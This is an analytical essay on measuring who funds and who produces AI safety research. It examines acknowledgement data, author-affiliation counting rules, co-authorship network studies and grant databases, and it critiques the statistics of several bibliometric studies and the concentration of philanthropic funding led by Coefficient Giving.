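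Acknowledgements also miss funding that passes through an intermediary. For example, the compilers of the conference dataset thank BlueDot Impact for a small grant, but not Coefficient Giving, a major funder of BlueDot. Coefficient Giving may therefore have helped pay for a dataset that counts how often papers credit it.

Acknowledgements also mostly omit companies' in-house research, which makes philanthropic funders look more important relative to companies than they are. They mostly omit grants for courses, offices or conferences as well, so they miss some of what philanthropic funders spend.

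### Papers without a listed funder or organisation

The share of safety papers with a link to a listed organisation fell from 56% in 2019 (5 of 9) to 16% in 2026 (150 of the 954 available papers). Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 81%. A better comparison is with all the papers from 2019 to 2025. Subtracting the 2026 papers from the totals leaves about 450 linked papers out of 1,350 for those years, which is one in three, or about twice the 2026 share.

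The most natural explanation is that many researchers outside the established safety organisations have started to publish on safety. Linked papers increased from 5 to 150, but other papers increased from 4 to 804. An outdated list could have the same effect, since it may lack new safety organisations and Coefficient Giving's new name, which papers from 2026 may use. The compilers would need to update the list and rerun the search to tell how much of the fall comes from these gaps.

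Unlinked papers may still have had funders that were not on the list. The fall therefore shows that the listed organisations played a smaller role in conference papers, but it does not show a shift towards unfunded work.

The conferences may also differ in how completely authors name their funders. NeurIPS requires a funding statement in the final paper. ICML, in its *Peer-review Ethics*, asks authors to disclose financial conflicts of interest, such as industry funding, during submission. These disclosures need not appear in the published paper, so a keyword search of published papers could miss them.

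The three conferences cover only a small part of what others count as AI safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, estimates in *AI safety* that researchers published 31,270 English-language articles on the subject between 2017 and 2022. The conference dataset has 114 safety papers for 2019 to 2022. ETO covers two more years and all kinds of outlets, but those differences alone seem unlikely to explain a ratio of more than 270 to 1, so ETO probably also uses a broader definition. The 5% figure for papers crediting Open Philanthropy may not apply to ETO's articles, since a broader corpus probably contains more government-funded work.

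### Industry funding in AI research generally

Acknowledgement data on AI as a whole cover companies and governments better. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used funding data from Scopus to analyse 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences, mainly for 2018 to 2022. The conferences include ICLR, ICML and meetings on computer vision, language processing and information retrieval. NeurIPS is missing because the version of Scopus used did not cover it.

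Gnewuch and Ruas started with 78,333 funder names from the conference papers and from papers up to two citation steps away. One person reviewed the 4,206 most common names, which made up 5% of the names but 74% of all occurrences. The reviewer classed a funder as industry if it was neither public nor non-profit, which gave 382 company names. Merging variants such as "Amazon" and "Amazon Research" reduced these to 216 companies. A program then searched the rarer names for close matches to these companies and found another 2,754 company names.

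This method works well for a large company with many programmes, but it can miss a small company that funds only a few papers. If the reviewer couldn't identify a funder, Gnewuch and Ruas treated it as no funding, so the unfunded group includes some funded papers. They often call the industry group "Big Tech", but it includes any company they could identify.

About 10% of the papers credited industry funders, 51% credited public or non-profit funders, and the other 40% or so credited no funder. Industry's share was highest in language processing, at 11%. It was 10% at the two machine learning conferences, where 53% of papers had no recorded funder.

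The share of papers with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The earliest figures are unreliable because Scopus added funding information only in 2013. The rise after 2016 is more credible, although better indexing may have contributed to it. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that the share fell after 2020 partly because companies published on their own websites or as preprints instead of at conferences. If so, the share could fall even while companies spent more on research.

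The group without recorded funding combines papers by unfunded academics, papers whose funders Scopus missed, and in-house company papers whose authors thanked nobody. Gnewuch and Ruas argue that acknowledgements measure industry influence more precisely than affiliations do. That is reasonable for money that companies give to outside researchers, but not for in-house research.

### Papers with both public and private funders

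The three group sizes in Gnewuch and Ruas's comparison add up to 49,811, so each paper belongs to exactly one group. They don't explain how they classified papers that credit both a company and a science agency, which may be common. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) studied 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite AI models, about 80% of them in computer science. They used a language model to extract the funders and divided the papers into four groups.

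| Funders named in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Public only | 36.8% |
| Public and private | 12.2% |
| Private only | 2.6% |
| None identified | 48.3% |

Of the papers with a private funder, 82% also had a public one. If company-funded conference papers are similar, most of Gnewuch and Ruas's industry-funded papers may also have had public money. Comparing industry-funded with publicly funded papers would then partly mean comparing papers that have several funders with papers that have one.

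The two studies also classify philanthropic funders differently. Gnewuch and Ruas separate industry from everyone else, so Open Philanthropy would be in the same class as government agencies. Trišović and Sivaloganathan include all foundations in their private class, which puts Open Philanthropy with Google and Microsoft. Their public class includes universities. Neither scheme can show the size of philanthropic support, which matters much more in AI safety than in AI generally.

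Trišović and Sivaloganathan's largest group of papers, those with no identified funding, is also the hardest to interpret. About 44% of all the papers had no funding section or acknowledgement. Other papers in the group thanked people without naming a funder, or named one that the researchers could not classify. In computer science, the share of papers with public funding, alone or alongside private funding, fell from 52.5% in 2018–2022 to 44.8% in 2023–2025. This could mean that public money reached a smaller share of a fast-growing field, or that more authors did not name their funders.

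Only 940 papers, roughly 1.6% of those with identified funding, acknowledged free credits for a company's cloud service or AI models. The number that used such credits is probably higher, because some authors may not think of a free account as funding.

### How often other papers cite industry-funded work

Gnewuch and Ruas also asked whether industry-funded papers have more influence on the field, as measured by citations. For this they introduced the *Citation Preference Ratio* (CPR), which compares the citations that a group of papers receives with the number one would expect from the group's size:

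CPR(f) = C(f) / [C × N(f) / N]

C(f) is the number of citations to papers with funding type f, and C is the number of citations to all papers. N(f) and N are the corresponding numbers of papers. A CPR of 1 means that a funding type's share of citations equals its share of papers. Industry-funded papers are 9.6% of the total, so their CPR would be 1 if they received 96 of every 1,000 citations and 1.5 if they received 144.

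The CPR of industry-funded papers rose after 2019 and passed 1 by 2021. Unfunded papers had a higher CPR until 2022, but it had been falling since 2019. Gnewuch and Ruas interpret this as a growing preference for industry-funded work.

The age of the cited papers may also explain why the CPR of funded papers rose. The average reference in these papers is about five years old, so a paper from 2018 cites many papers from around 2013 or earlier. Scopus has little funding information for that period, and cited papers without it would count as unfunded. As authors cited newer papers, more of their references would have had a recorded funder. The CPR could therefore have risen even if authors' preferences had stayed the same. Restricting the cited papers to those published after 2013 would test this.

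Citation counts give more direct evidence.

| Funding type | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None recorded | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

The typical industry-funded paper has about twice as many citations as the typical publicly funded one. Gnewuch and Ruas report a larger difference as their main result, with 12% of industry-funded papers having a high citation impact, compared with 4% of publicly funded papers and 2% of unfunded ones. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, which is a misleading calculation.

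A group's h-index is the largest number h for which h of its papers have at least h citations each. Of the 4,801 industry-funded papers, 570 (12%) had at least 570 citations each. Of the 25,190 publicly funded papers, 893 (4%) had at least 893 each. A publicly funded paper therefore needed many more citations than an industry-funded one to count toward its group's percentage.

Dividing by the number of papers also favours small groups, because the h-index grows more slowly than the group. Suppose that two groups are equally well cited: in each, half of the papers have at least 200 citations, a quarter have at least 400, an eighth have at least 800, and so on. The share of papers with at least c citations is then 100/c, and a group of n papers has an h-index that satisfies

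h = n × 100/h, so h = 10√n

A group of 4,801 papers would have an h-index of 693, or 14% of its papers, while an equally well-cited group of 25,190 would have an h-index of 1,587, or 6%. The smaller group therefore appears more than twice as successful. In the real data the ratio is 3.3, so group size could account for a large part of it. The medians don't have this problem, and they are still higher for industry-funded papers.

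Gnewuch and Ruas also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and conclude that funding type explains 13.3% of the variation in citations. A correlation of 0.133 would explain only 1.8%, because the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation. They attribute the correlation to Levene's test, which checks whether groups have the same spread and does not measure correlation. The result is highly statistically significant, but even a tiny correlation would be significant in a sample of almost 50,000 papers.

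A twofold difference in medians can occur alongside a weak correlation, because citations vary enormously within each group. Neither figure shows that industry money made papers more influential, because companies may fund researchers who were already well known, or topics that attract many citations. Gnewuch and Ruas mention another possible explanation, that companies release software and datasets that many researchers use and cite, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. But a paper by Meta's staff would count as industry-funded only if it credited a company with funding it.

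### Insularity and breadth

Gnewuch and Ruas conclude that industry-funded research is more insular than unfunded research, meaning that it mostly cites other industry-funded papers. They measured this with *Outgoing Relative Citational Prominence*, which is the share of a group's citations that go to a given type of paper, minus the average of that share over all three groups.

Industry-funded papers scored 2 percentage points for citing other industry-funded papers, meaning the share of their citations that went to such papers was 2 points above the average across groups. For example, if 15% of their citations went to industry-funded work, compared with 12% for each of the other groups, the average would be 13% and the score would be 2. Most of their citations would still go to papers without industry funding.

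On the same measure, publicly funded and unfunded papers both favoured their own kind more than industry-funded papers did, which contradicts the conclusion about insularity. The conclusion might still hold if preferences were measured relative to each group's size. In the example, industry-funded papers cite their own kind 25% more often than the other groups do. If publicly funded papers gave 52% of their citations to publicly funded work and the other groups gave it 46%, their score would be 4 points, twice that of the industry-funded papers, but their relative preference would be only 13%. Gnewuch and Ruas don't report this relative comparison, so their data leave the question open.

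The evidence that industry-funded research is becoming more insular is also weak. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of references to industry-funded work grew at similar rates in industry-funded papers (41%), publicly funded papers (44%) and unfunded papers (39%). A gap of 2 points that grows by 41% becomes 2.8 points, so the score can rise even if the relative preference stays the same.

The breadth of citations differed little by funding source. Industry-funded papers gave 77% of their citations to the ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for publicly funded papers and 72% for unfunded ones. The same four fields led in every group, though industry-funded papers cited more linguistics and publicly funded papers cited more theoretical work. The industry figure is only two percentage points above the one for publicly funded papers, but Gnewuch and Ruas interpret it as a sign of lower thematic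 diversity. The gap may partly reflect which conferences companies fund most. Papers on language processing make up 31% of industry-funded papers, which would by itself raise citations to linguistics.

Industry-funded papers also cited slightly newer work. Their references were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 years for publicly funded papers and just over five years for unfunded papers. The gap of about seven weeks between industry-funded and publicly funded papers could come from differences between fields, since some fields cite newer work than others and companies don't fund all fields equally.

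## What author affiliations show about who does the research

Affiliations are the main public trace of companies' in-house research, which rarely appears in acknowledgements or grant records.

Language-processing research gives a rough idea of how much company work acknowledgements miss. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) counts 16,226 papers with at least one industry-affiliated author, 28% of its corpus. Gnewuch and Ruas found an industry funder in the acknowledgements of only 11% of language-processing papers. The two corpora cover different years and venues, but a gap this large suggests that many company employees write papers that name no company as a funder.

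Of the 16,226 papers with a company author, only 1,574 had no academic author. Companies' share of the corpus therefore falls from more than a quarter to 2.7% when papers with academic co-authors are excluded.

Affiliation data also misses research that companies never publish. In the *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, an online guide to research trends, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) warns that it has no way of knowing how much of this work exists.

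### Three counting rules

*Full counting* gives one credit to every organisation with an author on a paper. *Fractional counting* divides a single credit among the authors. *Lead-institution counting* gives the whole credit to the organisation that led the work, usually the first author's.

Suppose that a company, a university and a nonprofit publish four papers.

| Paper | Authors | Lead institution |
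|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three from the university, one from the company | University |
| 2 | Three from the nonprofit, one from the company | Nonprofit |
| 3 | Two from the company | Company |
| 4 | Two from the university | University |

The three rules produce these totals:

| Rule | Company | University | Nonprofit | All credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Fractional | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 4 |
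| Lead institution | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The company ranks first under full counting and a close second under fractional counting, and it ties with the nonprofit under lead-institution counting. One variant of fractional counting splits the credit for each paper equally among its organisations, however many authors each has. Under that variant the company is first again, with 2 credits to the university's 1.5 and the nonprofit's 0.5.

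*A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) notes that full and fractional counting may measure different concepts. Full counting measures how many papers an organisation took part in, while fractional counting comes closer to measuring how much of the work its staff did, if all authors contributed equally. Lead-institution counting tries to capture who ran the project, which the other two methods don't show.

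Full counts also add up to more than the number of papers, which can distort measures of concentration. In the example, the three organisations appear on 75%, 50% and 25% of the papers. Squaring and adding these shares gives 0.875, which looks like a near-monopoly. Using their shares of the six credits instead gives an HHI of 0.39, close to the values for fractional counting (0.37) and lead-institution counting (0.38).

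*Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) cites a check of 99 publication-counting studies, which found that the choice of counting rule could affect the results in two-thirds of them. Many such studies give no reason for the choice.

### How often companies lead joint papers

In AI research generally, counting papers by lead institution favours universities. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, extracted affiliations from the PDFs of 20,549 papers from two large conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, from 2010 to 2023. They found 1,919 papers with both company and academic authors. Since about 2012, academics have been first authors on roughly 80% of these joint papers.

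Another 18,353 papers had no company author, so companies alone wrote at most 277. Companies therefore took part in up to 2,196 papers, or 11% of the total, but led about 660, or 3%.

Yamauchi and Katsurai interpret first authorship as a sign of which side took the initiative. First authorship is a reasonable sign of who wrote the paper, but a weaker sign of who chose the question. A company researcher who proposes a topic to a doctoral student, supervises the experiments and provides the computing power may be listed last.

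Full counts also overlap in their ranking of companies. The joint-paper counts for the top ten companies add up to 2,105, more than the 1,919 joint papers in the corpus, because a paper with authors from two or more companies is counted once for each. The ranking treats Microsoft Research Asia (612 papers) and the rest of Microsoft (407) as separate companies. Google's count of only 57 reflects where its staff publish more than how much they collaborate.

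### Who leads the safety papers

The 2026 dataset of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS has counts by lead institution and by any affiliation. By lead institution, the top three are MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors (48 papers), Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal (46), and Google DeepMind (42). By any affiliation, Google DeepMind has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Google DeepMind's staff appear on 65 papers that the compilers credited to another lead institution or to none.

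The compilers applied the lead rule unevenly. A company counts as the lead only if its authors led the paper, so a single Google DeepMind co-author among university researchers is not enough. A fellowship programme, however, counts as the host even if the paper mentions it only in the acknowledgements. The compilers say they were deliberately lax in assigning non-corporate leads. As a result, they credited Mila with some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored, but did not do the same for Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Six papers separate first place from third, so applying the same rule to every organisation could well put Google DeepMind first.

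Google DeepMind's 107 papers are about 5% of the 2,300 with available full text. The three companies together have at most 232 papers, or 10%, and fewer if some papers have authors from two of them. Neither count shows that these companies write most of the safety research at the conferences. The dataset is less useful for comparing companies with universities, because the compilers' list does not cover every university.

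### A broader corpus with different leaders

ETO's Research Almanac ranks organisations by full counting, like the second set of figures above, but its corpus is much broader. ETO defines AI safety research as work to ensure that AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real use. This covers explainability, undesired bias, fairness methods, and testing systems in the settings where people use them, as well as alignment. The compilers of the conference dataset put much of this work in other classes. ETO normally leaves out general attempts to improve accuracy, most privacy research, and philosophical arguments about what fairness means.

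With this definition, universities and public institutes take the top six places for 2019 to 2024 in ETO's data.

| Organisation | Safety articles | Articles among the most-cited 10% | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 126 | 90 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 145 | 57 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 83 | 51 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | 86 | 74 |
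| Stanford University | 445 | 93 | 71 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 87 | 84 |
| Google | 363 | 119 | 200 |

Google ranks seventh by number of safety articles but third by number of highly cited ones. A third of its safety articles are among the most-cited 10% for their year, compared with a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's.

The ten companies with the most articles include IBM, Amazon and Bosch, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Baidu, in tenth place, has 76. Authors at American organisations wrote 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, which implies a corpus of about 56,000. The top ten companies appear on at most 1,787 articles, or 3% of the corpus. In the narrower conference dataset, three companies appear on up to 10%. Companies therefore look considerably more important in the conference dataset, although missing affiliations in ETO's data may explain some of the difference.

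According to ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying corpus, ETO selects the articles from a database of more than 280 million, which it compiles from five sources, including OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and arXiv. One model picks out the AI papers, and a second identifies the safety papers among them. To train the second model, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and marked each as relevant to safety or not. Two people independently marked 256 of the papers and agreed on 75%. The team then wrote 83 simple rules, most of them based on keywords or dates, to give provisional labels to these papers and 15,000 others, and trained the final classifier on those labels.

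The classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% against the human labels. If these rates hold for the whole corpus, about 15,000 of the 56,000 articles don't meet ETO's definition, and the classifier missed about 10,000 that do. Carnegie Mellon leads Tsinghua by only 58 articles, so classification errors could change which is first. The corpus also includes only articles with an English title or abstract, which probably lowers the counts for Chinese organisations.

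Cleaning the affiliation data can change the ranking too. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* describes the edition for 2018 to 2023, in which Google ranked first, ahead of Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. In the edition whose coverage ends a year later, Google ranked seventh. Between the two editions, ETO built a new system for matching affiliations to organisations and stopped using Web of Science, which removed about 7% of its publications. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* warns that some publication counts fell because affiliations were corrected, so Google's fall may be partly or even mostly a correction. Applying the new system to the 2018–2023 articles would show how much of the fall came from the change of method.

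How a corpus is assembled can also determine which organisations rank highest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, assembled 1,780 safety papers by extending an earlier collection with papers from 35 prominent safety laboratories and individual researchers. This method makes sense for their purpose, comparing the topics of safety and ethics research, because safety has no main conference of its own. But a ranking of institutions from the same corpus would favour those 35.

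### Who works with whom

Two studies of co-authorship look at connections between researchers instead of the number of papers. The first, *What holds AI safety together?* (2026), is the work of doctoral students in social science. They collected 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions, and linked two institutions whenever their staff had written a paper together. If a paper had *a* authors from one institution and *b* from the other, the strength of the link was

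ln(1 + a × b)

Ten authors split evenly between two institutions give a link strength of ln 26, or about 3.3, while a nine-to-one split gives ln 10, or about 2.3. The students then calculated each institution's *eigenvector centrality*, which is high if the institution has strong links to other central institutions.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most papers but ranked well below elite universities in centrality. The students conclude that the companies are insular. The low ranking is partly due to the measure, because a paper by thirty Anthropic employees raises Anthropic's paper count without linking it to any other institution. A company with low centrality can also have great influence, since other researchers can adopt its methods without writing a paper with its staff.

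The students also mapped links between individual authors. Fewer than 10% of authors listed different affiliations on different papers, but these authors made up over 60% of those above the 75th percentile of *betweenness centrality*, a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest chain of co-authors between two others. Most of them had moved between sectors in mid-career. The comparison exaggerates their role somewhat, because an author needs at least two papers to show a change of affiliation, and authors with more papers have more chances to connect people. Comparing authors with the same number of papers would be fairer.

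The students chose the papers by hand, which could have shaped these results. They wanted the papers that practitioners regard as the canon, so they started from landmark papers, followed social media and two online forums, searched for other work by prominent researchers, and checked their selection against four reading lists. Searching for prominent researchers' other work adds authors who already have connections, so the network will look dense and a few people will look central. Two of the reading lists came from Berkeley and Harvard, so they may have favoured papers by university researchers. A canon also leaves out most work by newcomers, whose links might form separate clusters.

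The students considered selecting papers by keyword but feared that this would distort the picture of such a fragmented field. They plan to repeat the analysis with a larger, less selective corpus. If the companies still have many papers and low centrality, hand selection is less likely to explain the pattern.

Roytburg and Miller used a larger and more systematic corpus in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. They scored each author based on the share of safety keywords in that author's papers. To study collaboration, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

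They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Of the collaborations involving safety researchers, 73.5% were only among safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. The overall figure is higher because it counts each collaboration between the groups once, while the two separate figures each include all of those collaborations. If researchers in groups of these sizes paired at random, about half of collaborations would stay within a group, so the two groups are clearly separated.

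However, the method probably overstates the separation. Two people who write a safety paper together both get safety keywords from it, so the collaboration itself makes their scores more alike. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but shuffling removes this effect from the comparison, so the test doesn't measure it. Scoring each pair of authors only on papers they wrote separately would avoid the problem.

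The groups in this study are based on topic, not employer, so the 83.1% figure does not show whether companies and universities work together. It does help explain why institutional rankings depend so much on the definition of safety. If safety and ethics researchers are mostly different people, adding research on bias and fairness to a corpus brings in many new authors, and probably many new employers.

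### Affiliations for all of arXiv

Until recently, anyone who wanted to count affiliations in preprints had to extract them first. In February 2026, COMET released a dataset of affiliations for about 2.8 million arXiv papers, nearly everything on the server up to December 2025. A language model extracted 12.1 million pairs of authors and affiliations from the papers. A matching program then linked 75.8% of the pairs to an organisation in the ROR registry.

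The other 24.2%, or about 2.9 million pairs, have no identifier, but the dataset keeps the affiliation text the model extracted. This is useful for AI safety, where many organisations are small or new and may not be in ROR. Researchers can search the text for the names of organisations that a count of identifiers would miss.

Missing identifiers also affect how organisations are sorted into sectors. ETO assigns no type to an organisation without a ROR identifier, so a start-up missing from the registry does not count as a company. Nonprofits can be misclassified even when they have identifiers. Yamauchi and Katsurai used only two classes, academia and industry, and counted everything that ROR doesn't list as a company as academia. Under their scheme, an independent safety nonprofit in ROR would count as academic, even if companies paid for all its work.

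COMET excluded about 10,000 papers, less than 0.4% of the total, because they were too long for the model to process. These may include some of the technical reports that AI companies publish about their models. The same research can also appear as both a preprint and a conference paper, with different affiliations if an author has changed jobs. Buttrick reports in *UC3 New Year Series* that another COMET project found more than 730,000 new links between arXiv preprints and their published versions, which would help researchers avoid counting such work twice.

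The dataset covers all subjects on arXiv and doesn't label safety papers. To count companies' safety preprints, a researcher would have to combine it with a classifier such as ETO's, and errors in either would affect the count.

### Double affiliations

Some authors list a company and a university on the same paper. *The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia* (Hottenrott, Rose and Lawson, 2019) studied 22 million scientific journal articles from 40 countries and found that the share of authors with more than one affiliation of any kind rose from about 10% in 1996 to 16% in 2019. By then, almost one article in three had such an author. Most of these multiple affiliations combined academic institutions, so the figures don't show how common ties to companies are.

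Hottenrott and colleagues illustrate how listing a second affiliation can change rankings with a university that has four researchers, a college with three and a research institute with two. Each researcher publishes one article. If two of the university's researchers also list the institute, the institute's count rises from two to four and it overtakes the college, although nobody has done more research.

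Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's own paper is an example from AI safety. Gyevnár, the first author, lists Carnegie Mellon, and Kasirzadeh lists both Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind. Under full counting, each organisation gets one credit. Under fractional counting, with Kasirzadeh's half split equally between her two employers, Carnegie Mellon gets 0.75 and Google DeepMind 0.25. If only the lead institution is credited, Google DeepMind gets nothing, and a program that reads only each author's first affiliation would also miss it.

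Full counting is therefore the best of the three rules for finding papers with any tie to a company, but it counts a paper whose only tie is a part-time post the same as one produced entirely in-house. An affiliation does not show which employer paid for a paper or whether the company had any say in it.

### Job moves

ETO credits a paper to the employer its author lists, even if she later moves. If a researcher spends two years on a project at a university, joins a company shortly before publication and lists only the company, the paper counts as corporate although the university paid for the work. Work that a company paid for can likewise count as non-corporate if the researcher leaves before publication.

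Job moves also affect trends in affiliation. When a company hires an established safety researcher from a university, the company's paper count tends to rise and the university's tends to fall, even if she continues the same research. A growing corporate share may therefore reflect hiring rather than a change in what people study. Totals over many years still credit her earlier papers to the university. If more researchers have moved from universities to companies than the other way, a ten-year total will understate how many safety researchers companies now employ.

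### Fellowships

Fellowships make affiliations even harder to interpret because they often bring together people with different employers. Suppose a doctoral student spends three months at MATS and writes a paper with a mentor from Google DeepMind. She may list MATS, her university or both. In the conference dataset, MATS would normally be the lead institution, and Google DeepMind would appear only in the count of any affiliation. If the mentor advised her but was not a co-author, Google DeepMind would appear in neither count.

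Commenters on *What holds AI safety together?* raised the same problem. One pointed out that nonprofit fellowships borrow mentors from other institutions, which might help explain why universities look so central. The same commenter estimated that about 185 papers had MATS contributions, nearly as many as the study's whole corpus. The students agreed that coding affiliations could be ambiguous, since fellows may list their graduate programmes, which credits universities with work done close to industry.

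Companies also run fellowships. The conference dataset lists the Anthropic Fellows programme, like MATS, as a host organisation. Counting the programme's papers separately from Anthropic's would understate the company's role, while grouping them with MATS papers in a general fellowship category would make company-funded research look independent.

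## What grant databases show about the concentration of money

Researchers learn how much funders paid from the funders' own grant lists, US tax filings, public registries of government awards, and databases that combine all of these. Acknowledgements and affiliations don't show amounts.

### Where the figures come from

Funders publish the most detailed lists of grants. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each of its funds has a public database that lists the vast majority of the fund's grants, usually within a few months of the award. Coefficient sometimes waits for the recipient to announce a grant first, and it groups some similar grants in one entry. In rare cases it leaves a grant out because publication could endanger the recipient or make the work less effective.

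A few missing grants can greatly change a funder's total. Besides the $160 million grant announced in July 2026, Manifund found that Coefficient's database lacked a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and $10 million for a new institute. Together, these total at least $240 million, about as much as Coefficient's main AI fund had listed for 2026 by November.

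Smaller funders' lists have gaps too. The public database of the Long-Term Future Fund, a fund that closed in August 2026, contains 700 grants worth $30.6 million, but *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the announcement of its successor, gives a total of more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Manifund publishes every grant made on its platform and recommends other funders for confidential projects, so secrecy affects some funders' lists more than others.

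Tax filings provide a partial check. US private foundations file a yearly return that lists each grant's recipient, purpose and amount. But many large donors give through a *donor-advised fund*, an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants. The charity's return lists the recipients but not which account paid them. Others give through private companies, which file no such public return. Inside Philanthropy, a news outlet that covers giving, warns that this limits what outsiders can check, even if the donor runs an excellent grant database.

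Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* says that it typically recommends grants that other bodies then pay. These bodies include Good Ventures and donor-advised funds at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust. Anyone who looked only at Good Ventures' tax returns would miss the grants that the two charities paid.

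Government registries list awards to outside researchers, usually with a title, recipient and amount. They don't normally label an award as AI safety, and they leave out the salaries of a public institute's own staff.

The largest compilation is Manifund's *Trace*, which draws on funders' lists, tax filings, recipients' disclosures and an archived copy of a defunct funder's website. By November 2026 it covered $3.5 billion from more than 800 funders. *Announcing Trace* puts the total at $2.8 billion when the database launched in August, but much of the increase since then may reflect better coverage of old grants rather than new giving. AI assigns most of the topic labels, and Manifund enters its own best guesses for funders that don't report their giving. For example, Trace credits the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools money from several donors, with $47 million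 since its foundation, but itemised grants make up only 9% of this.

### Coefficient Giving's share

Manifund's funder bulletin has the most convenient figures for comparing funders in a single year. The table gives them in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Description | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly funded by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | 409 | 1,000 |
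| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Mainly funded by the investor Jaan Tallinn | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| AISTOF | Fund with several donors | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| Manifund | Public grantmaking platform | 6 | 8 |
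| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose 2025 figure appears here | 1.2 | 4 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Astralis Foundation | European fund with more than a dozen donors | No figure | 100 |
| Lightcone Commons | Joint grant round for several donors | 0 | 45 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | About 0 | 11 |
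| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of a German investor | No figure | 10 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient provided 409/566, or 72%, of the listed money in 2025. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) was

(409² + 60² + 35² + 30² + 15² + 10² + 6² + 1.2²) / 566.2² = 0.54

The money was slightly more concentrated than if two funders had each given half, which would produce an HHI of 0.50. Coefficient's squared share alone is 0.52, so errors in the smaller funders' figures hardly affect the result unless they are big enough to change Coefficient's share.

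For 2026, Coefficient's expected share falls to 54% and the HHI to 0.33, the same as for three equal funders. Nearly all of this apparent diversification comes from additions to the list. Among the eight funders with figures for both years, Coefficient's share falls only from 72% to 70%, and the HHI from 0.54 to 0.51. One of the additions, Astralis, was already a funder. It had given more than $30 million in its first 18 months, but the bulletin has no figure for its 2025 giving.

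The OpenAI Foundation has the largest effect on measured concentration. Without it, Coefficient's share in 2026 would be 62% and the HHI would be 0.42. Much of the foundation's expected $250 million may not count as AI safety in a narrow sense.

Counting grants understates how concentrated the money was in 2025. Among the five funders with a count of grants or funded projects for that year, Coefficient made 232 of the 511 grants, or 45%, but provided 89% of the money. Acknowledgement counts may also understate a large funder's share because they don't reflect the size of each grant.

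### How firm the shares are

Most of the bulletin's figures are estimates. Coefficient's $409 million for 2025 is the sum of two public lists: $324 million from its main AI fund and $85 million from its fund for global catastrophic risks. If only the main AI fund counts as AI safety, Coefficient's share is 67% and the HHI is 0.48. The lists also change after the year ends. The 2025 total for the catastrophic risks fund fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in autumn 2026, apparently because Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants.

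The $1 billion expected for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks. If AI's main fund received the same share as in 2025, it would get about $790 million, and Coefficient would account for 48% of the listed total.

Longview's figure for 2026 is even less certain. In the summer edition of the bulletin, Manifund estimated about $350 million by doubling the growth in Longview's published total during the first half of the year. By November it had replaced this estimate with $200 million, a target from a recruitment page that Longview has since removed. Using the $350 million estimate would reduce Coefficient's share in the November list from 54% to 50%.

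Some money appears twice because funders on the list give to one another. BlueDot has a three-year grant from Coefficient, and AISTOF made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund. These overlaps are small compared with the total. Removing BlueDot from the list would change Coefficient's 2026 share by less than half a percentage point.

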